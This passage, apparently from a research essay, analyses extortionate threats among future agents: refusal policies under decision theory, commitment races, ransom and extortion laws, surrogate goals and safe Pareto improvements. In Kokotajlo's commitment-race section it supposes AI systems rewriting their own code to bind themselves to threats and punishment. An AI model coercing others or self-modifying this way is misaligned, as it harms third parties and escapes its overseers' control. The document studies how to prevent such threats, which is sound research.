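Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will make most spending altruistic, however, because some selfish wants may never fade. A person might want as many blissful copies of himself as possible, or collect galaxies, or build endless shrines to his own image. Another might want larger works of art than a rival has. Such a person gains when the rival loses something, so he gives up less by harming the rival. They add that billionaires, who have already satisfied most ordinary wants, give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their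 combined $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

Satisfied people might therefore drop out of the competition and leave most resources to those who always want more. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the population. If 1% of all people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of this group. The other 90% would want more resources for other purposes, and could exploit the altruists' concern for others.

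Trade may not give these agents much of an alternative to threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agents with linear values are especially unlikely to gain much by trading with each other, because each may want to turn resources into something very specific that is worthless to the others. But a threat can bring Alice resources even if she and Bob have nothing to gain by working together. Growing wealth could therefore reduce the number of agents who want to make threats while leaving most resources with agents who do.

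The capacity to harm may grow more slowly than the number of threats. If Bob gives in, Alice still has the 10 units she set aside to hurt the animals, and she can use them to threaten someone else. If only one victim in a hundred refuses, the same 10 units will support about a hundred threats on average. She might not need to set anything aside, because computers that could run suffering minds could do useful work until somebody refused her. Anthis similarly notes, as an argument against worrying too much, that threats may rarely need to be carried out to work. But this limits the harm only if refusals remain rare, and it means threats take fewer resources to attempt.

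Distance would make threats harder to use. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, and a message across the Milky Way and its reply would take about 200,000 years. Alice would struggle to collect a payment or check that Bob was using his resources as she wished, and Bob would struggle to check whether she had hurt anyone. Her commitment to the threat would also have to last until his answer arrived. Distance gives less protection against the harm itself, since Alice can create suffering where she lives, and agents could still threaten their neighbours.

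Better defences have a similar weakness, because they protect Bob and his property but not the animals on Alice's land. Total losses from threats might fall while a growing share of the remaining threats involve the suffering of third parties.

### One dominant power or many

Concentrating power in a single agent would not rule out threats. A dominant agent would have no rivals to fear, but it could still threaten weaker agents, and with less risk of retaliation. It might also cause suffering out of cruelty or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Before it became dominant, it and its rivals would have strong reasons to threaten each other, because whoever fell behind could lose everything.

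Moorhouse and MacAskill also count concentrated power as an obstacle to a very good future. They place much of their hope in trade between moral views, and when few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct view. Eliminating rivals could therefore prevent threats but also remove the only agents who would have used resources well.

A second power might make weaker agents safer or put them in more danger. If they can get what they need from either power, neither can demand much from them, as in the example where one approval is enough. But they may have to meet both powers' demands if each power can ruin them on its own.

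Several strong powers would form fewer pairs than hundreds of small ones, and each would have the resources to study the others closely, which should reduce mistakes. But the remaining mistakes would cause more harm. For example, if a civilisation has 1 billion units of resources split equally among a hundred powers, and threateners demand a tenth of what their victims own, one executed threat causes at least 1 million units of harm. If only two powers share the resources, it causes at least 50 million. The total harm could then depend on whether one power refuses a single demand, rather than on how often threats fail on average, as it would with many powers.

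## Whether refusal or law can stop threats from being made

Alice threatens Bob because she thinks he might pay. If she knew he would never pay, she would lose 1 by carrying out the threat and could gain nothing by making it, so she would leave him and the animals alone. Bob might therefore protect himself by resolving never to pay, provided that Alice learns of this and takes it into account. A society could also try to protect people like him by forbidding threats or forbidding victims to pay.

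### Agents that never pay

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts the victim will pay.

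Suppose her letter arrives. Under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause from now on, the victim should pay $1,000 to save $1,000,000, because the program is already running. But the blackmailer sent the letter only because she foresaw this reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks how the world would look if that procedure had a different output. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so if it led to refusal, she would have predicted that and never run the program. An agent that follows this theory therefore refuses, and so never receives a letter.

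Refusal can still be the better policy if the blackmailer makes occasional mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. People who would refuse then lose $900 on average, while people who would pay always lose $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends refusing even after the letter arrives, when the victim knows that the information will come out as a result. It would recommend paying if the error rate were above 0.1%.

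Refusal is the better policy for Bob only if the error rate is below one in five. If the threatened harm were 50 million, the rate would have to be below one in 5 million. Refusal therefore becomes riskier as the threatened harm grows. Against a threat of astronomical suffering, it would be better only if threateners almost never misjudged their victims.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) present this kind of reasoning as a choice between policies instead of acts. The agent ignores what it has observed and compares always paying with never paying. In a sense, it acts as if it could not tell whether the threat was real or only part of the blackmailer's prediction. They see the idea as following Gauthier, whose early account also supported carrying out threats. Reasoning about policies could therefore lead Alice to punish every refusal and Bob to refuse every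 threat.

Derek Parfit considered a similar agent in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people share a desert island, and one makes the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Later, the master forgets this for a moment and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to ignore this threat, because ignoring it was disastrous for him and better for nobody.

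Yudkowsky and Soares would judge the man's way of deciding by how well it serves him overall, because an agent who makes exceptions in emergencies invites people to create emergencies. They note that even followers of causal decision theory would pay to bind themselves to refuse. Both sides therefore agree that being known to refuse can be useful, but they disagree about whether refusing is rational once the threat has arrived. That disagreement matters less for the animals than whether refusers actually receive fewer threats.

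### Conceding some of the time

Refusing every bad deal is wasteful when the other side has made an honest mistake about what is fair. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin recommends a more forgiving rule from a story by Yudkowsky about children who divide twelve sweets. One child proposes a split. If the other accepts, they divide the sweets that way. Otherwise, neither gets any.

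Suppose a fair split is 6:6, but the first child proposes to keep 7 sweets and give away 5. The second child should accept with a probability just under 6/7. The first child then gets slightly less than 6 sweets on average, which is worse than the fair split, and the second still gets 5 sweets about 86% of the time. If the proposal is 8:4, the second child should accept with a probability below 6/8 by a slightly wider margin, so that the first child gets less on average from a greedier proposal.

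A reader suggested a simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. An offer of 4 out of 10 would then succeed 40% of the time. This rule also makes a fair offer the most profitable one, but Samin points out that the original rule accepts the same 4 out of 10 offer 83% of the time, so it wastes much less.

Applying the rule to threats requires one change. A fair result for Alice is whatever she would have had without the threat, so Bob has to keep her average gain below zero. If he concedes with probability *q*, her average gain is

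10*q* − (1 − *q*),

which is below zero only if *q* is less than 1/11. If she commits herself to the threat anyway, she will carry it out more than 10 times in 11. In general, if she demands *d* and would lose *c* by following through, he must concede with a probability below *c*/(*c* + *d*).

| Proposal | Proposer's result if the other side accepts | Proposer's result if it refuses | Acceptance rate must stay below |
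|---|---|---|---|
| Split of 7:5 | 7 | 0 | 86% |
| Split of 8:4 | 8 | 0 | 75% |
| Split of 11:1 | 11 | 0 | 55% |
| Threat with a cost of 5 | +10 | −5 | 33% |
| Threat with a cost of 1 | +10 | −1 | 9% |
| Threat with a cost of 0.1 | +10 | −0.1 | 1% |

A child whose proposal fails loses the 6 sweets a fair offer would have brought, so a modest risk of refusal is enough to discourage greed. Alice loses only 1 when Bob refuses, so he has to refuse nearly always to deter her. The less a threatener loses by carrying out the harm, the closer the forgiving rule comes to never conceding, and agents who want high leverage will look for harms they can inflict with little loss to themselves.

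The rule also hurts Bob if Alice ignores it. If he gives in one time in eleven, he loses about 46 per threat on average, compared with 10 if he always gives in. He benefits only if the rule cuts the number of threats to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The animals benefit only if it prevents even more threats, because Alice would not hurt them at all if Bob always gave in. However, always giving in might attract more threateners and larger demands.

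Bob can apply the rule only if he also knows roughly how much Alice would lose by carrying out the threat. Samin advises a victim who knows nothing about this loss not to give in. But no rate of concession can deter a sufficiently spiteful threatener. If Alice gained 20 by hurting the animals, she would profit whether Bob gave in or refused.

Repeated offers cause another problem. In the discussion below Samin's post, a reader describes a proposer who begins with an 11:1 split, moves to 10:2 if the responder refuses, and continues until the responder accepts. A responder that judges each offer separately never does better than a fair split and often does worse. It could refuse to consider any further unfair offers, but a proposer dividing ten sweets could then demand 9, succeed about half the time, and fall back on 5:5 after a refusal, for an average of 7. Samin suggests that the responder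 reject every opening offer and explain the rule before the proposer makes a final offer. The reader replies that people sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer, such as learning something new, and a responder cannot always distinguish this from a tactic.

### Threateners that do not look

All these rules assume that threateners adjust to what their victims would do. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her will swerve, because a boulder can't predict her response and standing firm wouldn't stop it. One reader of Samin's post observed that this gives agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Alice could do this by refusing to read Bob's code or by sending a representative who has no power to negotiate.

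Samin replies that a good refuser would swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody had set rolling to influence her. If Alice turned herself into a boulder because she expected people to swerve, she is still making a threat. This settles what Bob should do, as long as he can tell the two kinds of boulder apart, but it doesn't ensure that Alice will expect him to refuse.

Another reader argued that threateners and victims both have to decide whether to let their behaviour depend on the other side's. Suppose Alice either predicts Bob before deciding whether to threaten him, or commits to the threat without predicting him. Bob either refuses everyone, or refuses only those who predicted him and gives in to the rest.

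| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob refuses only those who predicted him |
|---|---|---|
| Alice predicts Bob first | No threat (0, 0) | No threat (0, 0) |
| Alice commits without looking | Alice carries out the threat (−1, −50) | Bob pays (+10, −10) |

Alice's result comes first in each pair. Two combinations are stable. If Bob refuses everyone, Alice does best to look first, and she makes no threat. If Alice never looks, Bob does best to pay. Each would like the other to adapt, and if neither does, the animals suffer.

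The stakes make this contest harder for Bob. Alice benefits from committing without looking unless she thinks there is more than a 10 in 11 chance that Bob refuses everyone. If Bob had to choose between refusing everyone and paying everyone, he would benefit from refusing only if fewer than one in five threateners committed without looking. These thresholds depend on the numbers in the example, but a threatener with high leverage can generally take more chances than a victim can.

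The same reader thinks some features of the world, such as the possibility that victims cooperate with each other, may favour an outcome without threats, while other features may favour threateners. Samin is more confident that smart agents will avoid threats. But when someone asked for a formal theory that would imply his results, another reader recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem about a year earlier. Without such a theory, it is hard to say whether Samin's confidence is justified.

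### Disagreement over what counts as a threat

A policy of refusing threats also requires recognising them, which brings back the problem of the baseline. One reader warned that people who try to follow Samin's rule will have a bad time if they ignore demands such as "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The bank would take the house because that benefits it, so the demand counts as a statement of what the bank would do anyway. Samin agrees, unless somebody trying to get people to pay has made the bank want to repossess houses.

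Criminal punishment is a harder case. Samin argues that smarter people would not respond to punishment that existed only to make them behave, although society could still imprison people to stop them committing further crimes. A reader objected that punishing one offender discourages others, so the state has its own reason to follow through. Alice has the same reason to punish Bob if she expects to threaten many people. Anyone who refuses threats but makes an exception for the state on these grounds would have to explain why Alice should not get the same exception.

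Disagreement about fairness can be destructive even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose two children each sincerely believe they deserve 7 of the 12 sweets. The first proposes 7:5. The second thinks the first deserves only 5, and so accepts with probability just under 5/7. As a result, both get nothing in more than two out of seven encounters. If they revise their ideas of fairness to avoid this, a stubborn opponent can gain by pretending to hold a more selfish view. One reader thought the rule, without such revision, might be almost as wasteful in complicated real situations as never giving in.

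### Commitment races

If committing first brings an advantage, agents may bind themselves before they have thought carefully about how. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could lead to disaster among consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's past malice created their options. Such agents are bullies, threatening anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but also cowards, giving in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation.

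In the game of chicken, the first driver to visibly throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. But if both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Being first can depend on what an agent knows when it commits, rather than on clock time. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before it learns much about the others. Their commitments may then be poorly chosen and incompatible.

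Even a commitment against bullying can have this result. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

These standards can conflict. Suppose two systems can divide 100 units of resources, but the second has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could have hoped for, which was 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so they get about 67 and 33. If the first system follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and asks for 67, its request is fair by its own standard but bullying by Nash's. Both systems bound themselves to fight over such a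 disagreement before they met, perhaps many years earlier.

One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit sooner than the others. They might therefore commit while still less wise than people, at least in some respects. He compares them to a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to bind herself to any threat she liked, she might have come to serious harm.

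Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are rather rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could bind themselves much more easily than people can, by changing their own code, and that some might be harder to retaliate against. They may also care less about reputation if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit weakness. He adds that people do make such threats, especially under anarchy. Sanctions are evidence for this last point, since governments carried out hundreds of threats against each other. Still, he says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

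Those who favour Yudkowsky's rule reply that agents have reason to race to commit first only if someone will reward the winner. If Bob's chance of conceding depends only on what Alice demands and what she would lose by following through, she gains nothing by committing before he does. This is a good reason for Bob to adopt the rule. However, Alice may still commit early if she expects to meet agents who haven't adopted it, and if she then meets Bob, the outcome is an executed threat.

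*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent system could resist pressure by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might help in a narrower case, by keeping a conflict from escalating into disaster when two sides race and their demands turn out to overlap slightly.

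### When many victims refuse together

Victims can deter threats more effectively by refusing together than by refusing alone. Suppose Alice can make the same committed threat to 1,000 people and cannot tell in advance who will pay. She profits only if more than one in eleven pay, so the threats are worthwhile if 91 people do.

Partial success could therefore be worse than complete failure. If everyone pays, Alice takes a lot of money but hurts no animals. If 90% refuse, she still profits and carries out 900 threats. If 92% refuse and she knows it, she carries out none. A campaign to make people refuse would increase the number of executed threats until enough people refused to make threats unprofitable, and then eliminate them, at least if threateners respond only to profit. Each victim would also have a private reason to pay and let others refuse. A law against payment could overcome this,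 but only if nearly everybody obeyed it.

Governments have tried collective refusal against kidnappers. The United States and Britain have long said they do not pay ransoms to terrorist groups, while several other European governments have reportedly paid or helped arrange payments. In 2014, the Islamic State released several European hostages, reportedly for ransom, and murdered American and British hostages. The policy of refusal clearly did not protect the hostages who were murdered. It is much harder to establish whether it protected other people, because kidnappers often take whoever is within reach, may value a murder as propaganda, and may not believe what governments say about ransoms, and because governments that pay have reasons to hide it.

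Italy went further in response to a long series of kidnappings by criminal gangs. A 1991 law required magistrates to freeze the property of kidnapped people and their close relatives, to make it harder for families to raise a ransom. Ransom kidnappings became much rarer during the 1990s. The law may have helped, but kidnappings had already fallen well below their 1970s peak, and police work against the gangs had improved. The law also gave families who wanted to pay a new reason not to tell the police, which makes the official numbers less reliable. The decline is consistent with the view that blocking payments deters threats, but the law's effect cannot be separated from these other factors.

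Most bans on ransomware payments are narrower. North Carolina and Florida forbid state and local public bodies from paying. In 2023, dozens of governments joined a pledge not to use central government funds for ransoms. In July 2025, the British government said it would go ahead with plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other businesses to notify it before paying. Elsewhere, private companies can often pay legally as long as the money doesn't go to someone under sanctions.

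These partial bans have a weakness if attackers do not check who their victims are. A criminal who infects thousands of networks at once may lock up a hospital's files without knowing that the hospital cannot pay. The ban then deters him only to the extent that it lowers his average income across all victims. Attackers who do check would have a reason to target private companies instead of hospitals. We could learn little from either response about how a universal ban would work.

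### Laws against threats

Other laws act on the threatener instead of the victim. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann suggests that the main thing preventing extortion today may be that it is illegal. He asks how future societies could keep effective punishments in very different conditions, such as after powerful AI arrives, and whether they could stop threateners from binding themselves to their threats. He also wonders whether a payment system could check that nobody is extorting the payer before it transfers money.

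Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many legal systems treat a threat to commit a crime, especially a violent one, as itself a crime. Most have a concept of duress, which applies when someone enters a contract unwillingly or has no reasonable alternative. A court can remove the threatener's gain by refusing to enforce such a contract, and can add to his losses by sending him to prison. Blackmail laws usually require a threat of harm to the victim.

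Alice's threat could escape all of these. If cruelty to animals is a crime where she lives, she is threatening to commit one, and the law can treat her like any other extortionist. If cruelty is legal there, or if she plans to use simulated minds that have no legal protection, she is threatening to do something lawful on her own property to beings that do not belong to Bob. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that existing laws do not draw the line to exclude threats like hers, and that drawing it objectively may be very difficult. They add that victims today usually have far fewer legal remedies when someone threatens to withhold a large amount of good.

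Whether a threat is legal doesn't depend only on whether the threatened act is legal. A person may legally tell Burt's wife about his affair, and may legally ask Burt for money, but in many countries commits blackmail by offering to keep quiet if he pays. Strikes and boycotts also combine a lawful act with a demand, but many countries protect them. In English law, the test is whether a demand made with menaces was unwarranted. The demand is warranted only if the person making it believed that he had reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces were a proper way to support it. This test works fairly well among people who share a rough idea of what is proper. Alice and Bob do not, and Alice might sincerely believe that her threat was an ordinary negotiating tactic.

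A broader law could forbid making another person worse off, by that person's own values, to gain a concession. It would cover Alice, but also a worker who threatens to strike or a believer who refuses to trade with people who insult his god. It would also reward agents for claiming to disvalue things. If Bob said he could not bear to see Alice build a factory, he might be able to treat her offer to cancel the factory for a fee as extortion.

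The simplest solution is to forbid the harm itself, whatever the reason for causing it. Nobody would have to decide whether Alice's farm was a business or a threat. But this works only for harms that lawmakers have recognised in advance and are willing to forbid, and Alice can look for one they have missed. A majority could also ban activities that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly, a danger Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss separately.

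### Whether everyone would accept a ban

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable", so they think threats could remain a danger even in a future with laws and courts. They don't explain this doubt in detail, but the example of Alice and Bob suggests some reasons for it.

A ban would leave both with 0. Alice can gain 10 from a successful threat, so she has no reason to accept the ban unless someone compensates her or she fears threats from others. If Bob compensates her for signing, he is giving her resources not to threaten him, which is close to what the ban was meant to prevent. Agents that are equally exposed to each other's threats would find it easier to agree. But an altruist has a great deal to fear from widespread threats, while an agent that cares only about its own distant projects may have little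 to fear.

Agreement might be easier before anyone knows which side they will be on. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people could be more willing to accept a common procedure for reflection now than after long reflection, because they do not yet know what they would come to value. The same could be true of a ban on threats, since someone who does not know whether she will turn out more like Alice or Bob has a reason to protect both.

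An early agreement would still have to last once people knew more. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent systems could make unbreakable contracts, which would help a treaty survive changes in power. Threateners could use the same technology to make their commitments unbreakable, so it would matter a lot whether the treaty or those commitments came first.

### What enforcement would require

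Suppose the authorities catch one threatener in ten. A penalty would have to take more than 100 from Alice to deter her from a threat that would gain her 10. If she owns only 50, no fine is large enough. The authorities would need to catch her more often or take away something she values more than her property. Penalties would also have to apply when she makes the threat or builds the machine, because punishing her only after she hurts the animals would be too late for them.

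Catching threateners would be difficult because both sides may want to keep a threat secret. Alice wants the money, and Bob may prefer to pay quietly if the law would stop him from paying. When the threatened harm is a simulation, inspectors would need access to any computer large enough to run it and a way to tell suffering from other kinds of computation. They would also need to be in the same star system already, since help from another star would take years to arrive.

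A body that could do all this would need the power to search every agent's computers, block transfers between agents and overpower the strongest of them. To recognise threats, it would also need to know what each agent disvalues most. If people with bad values gained control of it, they would be better placed to extort everyone else than any private threatener had been.

Dividing the powers of enforcement among agents with different values would reduce this danger, but it would bring back obstruction. If enforcement needs every agent's approval, any one of them can demand something in return, as regulators can when each has the power to stop production. If a majority is enough, the minority depends on the majority's idea of what counts as a threat.

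## Redirecting threats onto harmless targets

Refusal and law are meant to stop Alice from making threats. Oesterheld proposed giving her target a surrogate goal, an added aversion to something harmless, which would let her keep making threats but change what happens when one fails. In Baumann's example, the target cares strongly about preventing platinum spheres with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm, so Alice can threaten to make one. If the target refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she makes a sphere instead of causing suffering.

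Bob probably can't make himself hate platinum spheres, so suppose an AI agent manages his resources and answers threats for him. He designs it to mind a sphere exactly as much as the mistreatment of the animals. As before, Alice demands 10 and would lose 1 by hurting the animals. Suppose she would also lose 1 by making the sphere.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob's agent, as it decides | Bob, by his own values |
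|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent pays after either threat | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| The agent refuses and Alice hurts the animals | −1 | −50 | −50 |
| The agent refuses and Alice makes the sphere | −1 | −50 | 0 |

Alice's choice of target affects only Bob's loss. Her payoffs and the agent's stay the same, so neither has a reason to bargain differently.

The benefit is clearer in the main example of the private-information model, where Alice loses 10 each time she carries out a threat. If Bob's agent minds the sphere as much as it minds the animals' suffering, whatever that amount is, Alice still demands 45, carries out 45% of her threats and gains 20.25 on average. But she now carries them out by making spheres, so no animals suffer. Bob's average loss per threat falls from about 35 to about 25, all of which comes from the threats his agent gives in to.

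### When a threatener would accept the new target

Alice will threaten to make a sphere only if she believes that the agent acts on its aversion. Baumann considers whether an agent could pretend to have one, but a threatener who saw through the pretence would go back to the original target. An agent that really does hate spheres has a reason to hide it, because telling Alice invites her to threaten it with one. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the aversion into an AI system from the start. A future threatener might also check whether the aversion is real by running an accurate simulation of the agent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies a weaker assurance, promises that others can check only after the event. If Alice wrongly thinks the aversion is fake, she threatens the animals and the agent responds as it would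 have anyway, so Bob is no worse off than before.

Alice also needs a reason to prefer the sphere, since at equal cost she might still choose the animals. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a solution in which the agent concedes as readily to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If Alice fully trusts the agent, α needs to be only slightly above 1, and a higher value can make up for any doubts she has. Suppose α is 2, so that she can make a sphere for 5 instead of spending 10 on hurting the animals. In the model, her average gain rises from 20.25 to 22.56, while Bob's average payment rises only from 24.75 to 24.94. Most of her extra gain comes from spending less to carry out threats, so Bob can protect the animals at little extra expense.

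Alternatively, Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to threats against the animals. The main risk, according to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026), is that a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, and makes a real threat to an agent that has changed how it responds to such threats.

The agent should give in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to ordinary ones. If it refused more often because Bob no longer had much to lose, Alice would go back to threatening the animals, and if it refused less often, it would be easier to exploit. Baumann calls a change that avoids both problems "threatener-neutral". He worries that if a change made threats less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting it by attacking the original goal. Neutrality is hard to maintain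 because the price of platinum spheres could fall with better mining or rise with other uses of platinum. Ideally, the surrogate would become easier or harder to threaten whenever the original target did.

The surrogate should otherwise not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur, so hating them would rarely affect what the agent does. Baumann also suggests an aversion that takes effect only when someone makes a threat, although the agent would then have to distinguish threats from trades. The surrogate should be unrelated to the original goal. If Bob's agent hated all cruelty, for example, Alice could target both goals by threatening to hurt the animals. The agent's aversion should grow with the size of the sphere. Otherwise, a threatener who wanted to make a bigger threat might add the animals to it instead of threatening to make a bigger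 sphere.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Whether a deal qualifies depends on what would have happened without it, which the parties may disagree about. If Alice expects Bob to give in and he expects her to back down, they may find no compromise that both consider an improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave nobody worse off however the original game would have gone. A surrogate goal that works as intended is one example.

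In their setting, each player delegates a game to a representative whose judgement it trusts. Let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome that the representatives would reach, which the players cannot predict. The players can tell their representatives to play a different game, Γˢ, which allows only some of the original options and may assign different values to the outcomes. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff by its own original values, then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ when

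*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player *i*, with certainty.

The improvement is strict if at least one player has some chance of doing better. A change that helped both players on average but sometimes left one worse off would not qualify.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. A commission can back its decision with an army or send only the country's leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, a devastating war follows.

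The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, with Aliceland's listed first.

| Who demands the desert | Original game, with armies | New game, as the commissions value it | New game, as the countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
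| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. The leaders now have a harmless quarrel whenever they would have started a war. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was or agree on who deserves the desert.

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option if another would be better for them whatever the other side did, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It relies mostly on the second assumption. If Aliceland's commission became bolder because it knew that no war could follow, Bobbesia might end up with 0 where it would have had 1, and the change would no longer be safe.

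Neither country would want to disarm alone, so each could instruct its commission to play the new game if the other side's instructions are identical, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players who can write such instructions as computer programs can reach any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided the original game would have given each player at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it.

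Sometimes only one side has to change, as when Bob adopts a surrogate goal. In another example, two robots share a resource. The first is always tempted to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit her robot to not stealing, but this alone might change which of two projects the robots choose, possibly to the other owner's disadvantage. The first owner therefore also changes how her robot values the projects, so that the choice between them has the same structure as before.

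Some games need side payments. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give a version of chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second driver can also concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would always rather swerve than concede, but conceding gives the two a total of 8 to share instead of 6.

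The drivers agree to play the game with tokens first and let the result decide how they drive and what they pay each other. Each payoff *v* becomes *v*/2 + 2.5, so no outcome is worse for either driver and the game keeps its structure. If both tokens come up "don't swerve", the drivers crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9. If they could also commit to burning money, they could always swerve in this case and burn 5 each, for the same average payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that in randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger.

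These improvements are safe only for the players, who don't include the animals. Suppose Bob's agent adopted an aversion to cruelty towards another species that Bob didn't care about. Bob and Alice might both be content with this, but that species would suffer instead if the threat were carried out. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) allows for a broader standard, under which a safe improvement is better by whatever ranking of outcomes is chosen. A ranking that includes everyone who might suffer would rule out moving the cruelty to another species but could still allow the platinum sphere.

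### Agents that choose programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players don't try to estimate how their representatives would play. Agents that do might expect to win and so see no reason to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when such agents would adopt one anyway. In their model, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. Each player picks the program that maximizes its expected utility given its beliefs about the other player, but those beliefs may be wrong.

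In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting takes place and both players get 0. A player who is confident that the other will yield may submit a program that always insists on its favourite slot. If both players do this, no meeting takes place.

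A renegotiation program adds a second stage. It computes the outcome of running both players' default programs against each other. If that outcome would be wasteful and both players have named the same better alternative, it does its part in that alternative. Otherwise it follows its default. In the example, each player's default program could demand that player's favourite slot, while both players name the third slot as the alternative.

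By construction, adding renegotiation in this way is a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as with any program without renegotiation. The proof assumes that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Concluding that players would actually renegotiate also requires assuming that they do so when they expect to do equally well either way.

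The players may still disagree about which alternative to name, which could repeat the original conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable alternatives, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule chooses an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, they prove that each player can expect to do at least as well by adding certain fallback outcomes to its set. They also prove that if both players do this, each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling game, that lowest payoff is 1 for each player.

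Offering these fallbacks makes sense because they give the other player no more than it could have had by conceding completely, so it has no reason to provoke a conflict to get them. A more generous fallback might reward aggression.

For Bob, the worst efficient outcome is to give Alice everything she could demand. If she could demand only 10, the result would limit his loss to 10, however much harm she could threaten. If she could demand all he owns, he could lose all of it, but the limit still helps him if Alice can threaten harms that he minds far more than losing his property. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players cannot count on doing better than their worst efficient outcome.

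The model also requires players to read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. Alice would break the last condition by building her machine before Bob wrote his program. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without that condition, but the work needs more checking. He also reports that the published procedure is open to exploitation because it offers the fallback however aggressively the other side bargains. Making the offer depend on this seems to fix the flaw, though he has not yet confirmed the formal details.

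### Objections and replies

Baumann concedes that people cannot easily give themselves new goals, and thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for advanced AI systems. He adds that a whole society might instil a somewhat arbitrary goal in the next generation, and that strong reactions to burning flags or holy books may already work a little like surrogate goals. DiGiovanni argues that an agent need not change its preferences, as long as it adopts a policy of responding to surrogate threats as it would to real ones. But a person would find it hard to make such a policy believable, because Alice would wonder why Bob would pay 10 to prevent a sphere he doesn't mind.

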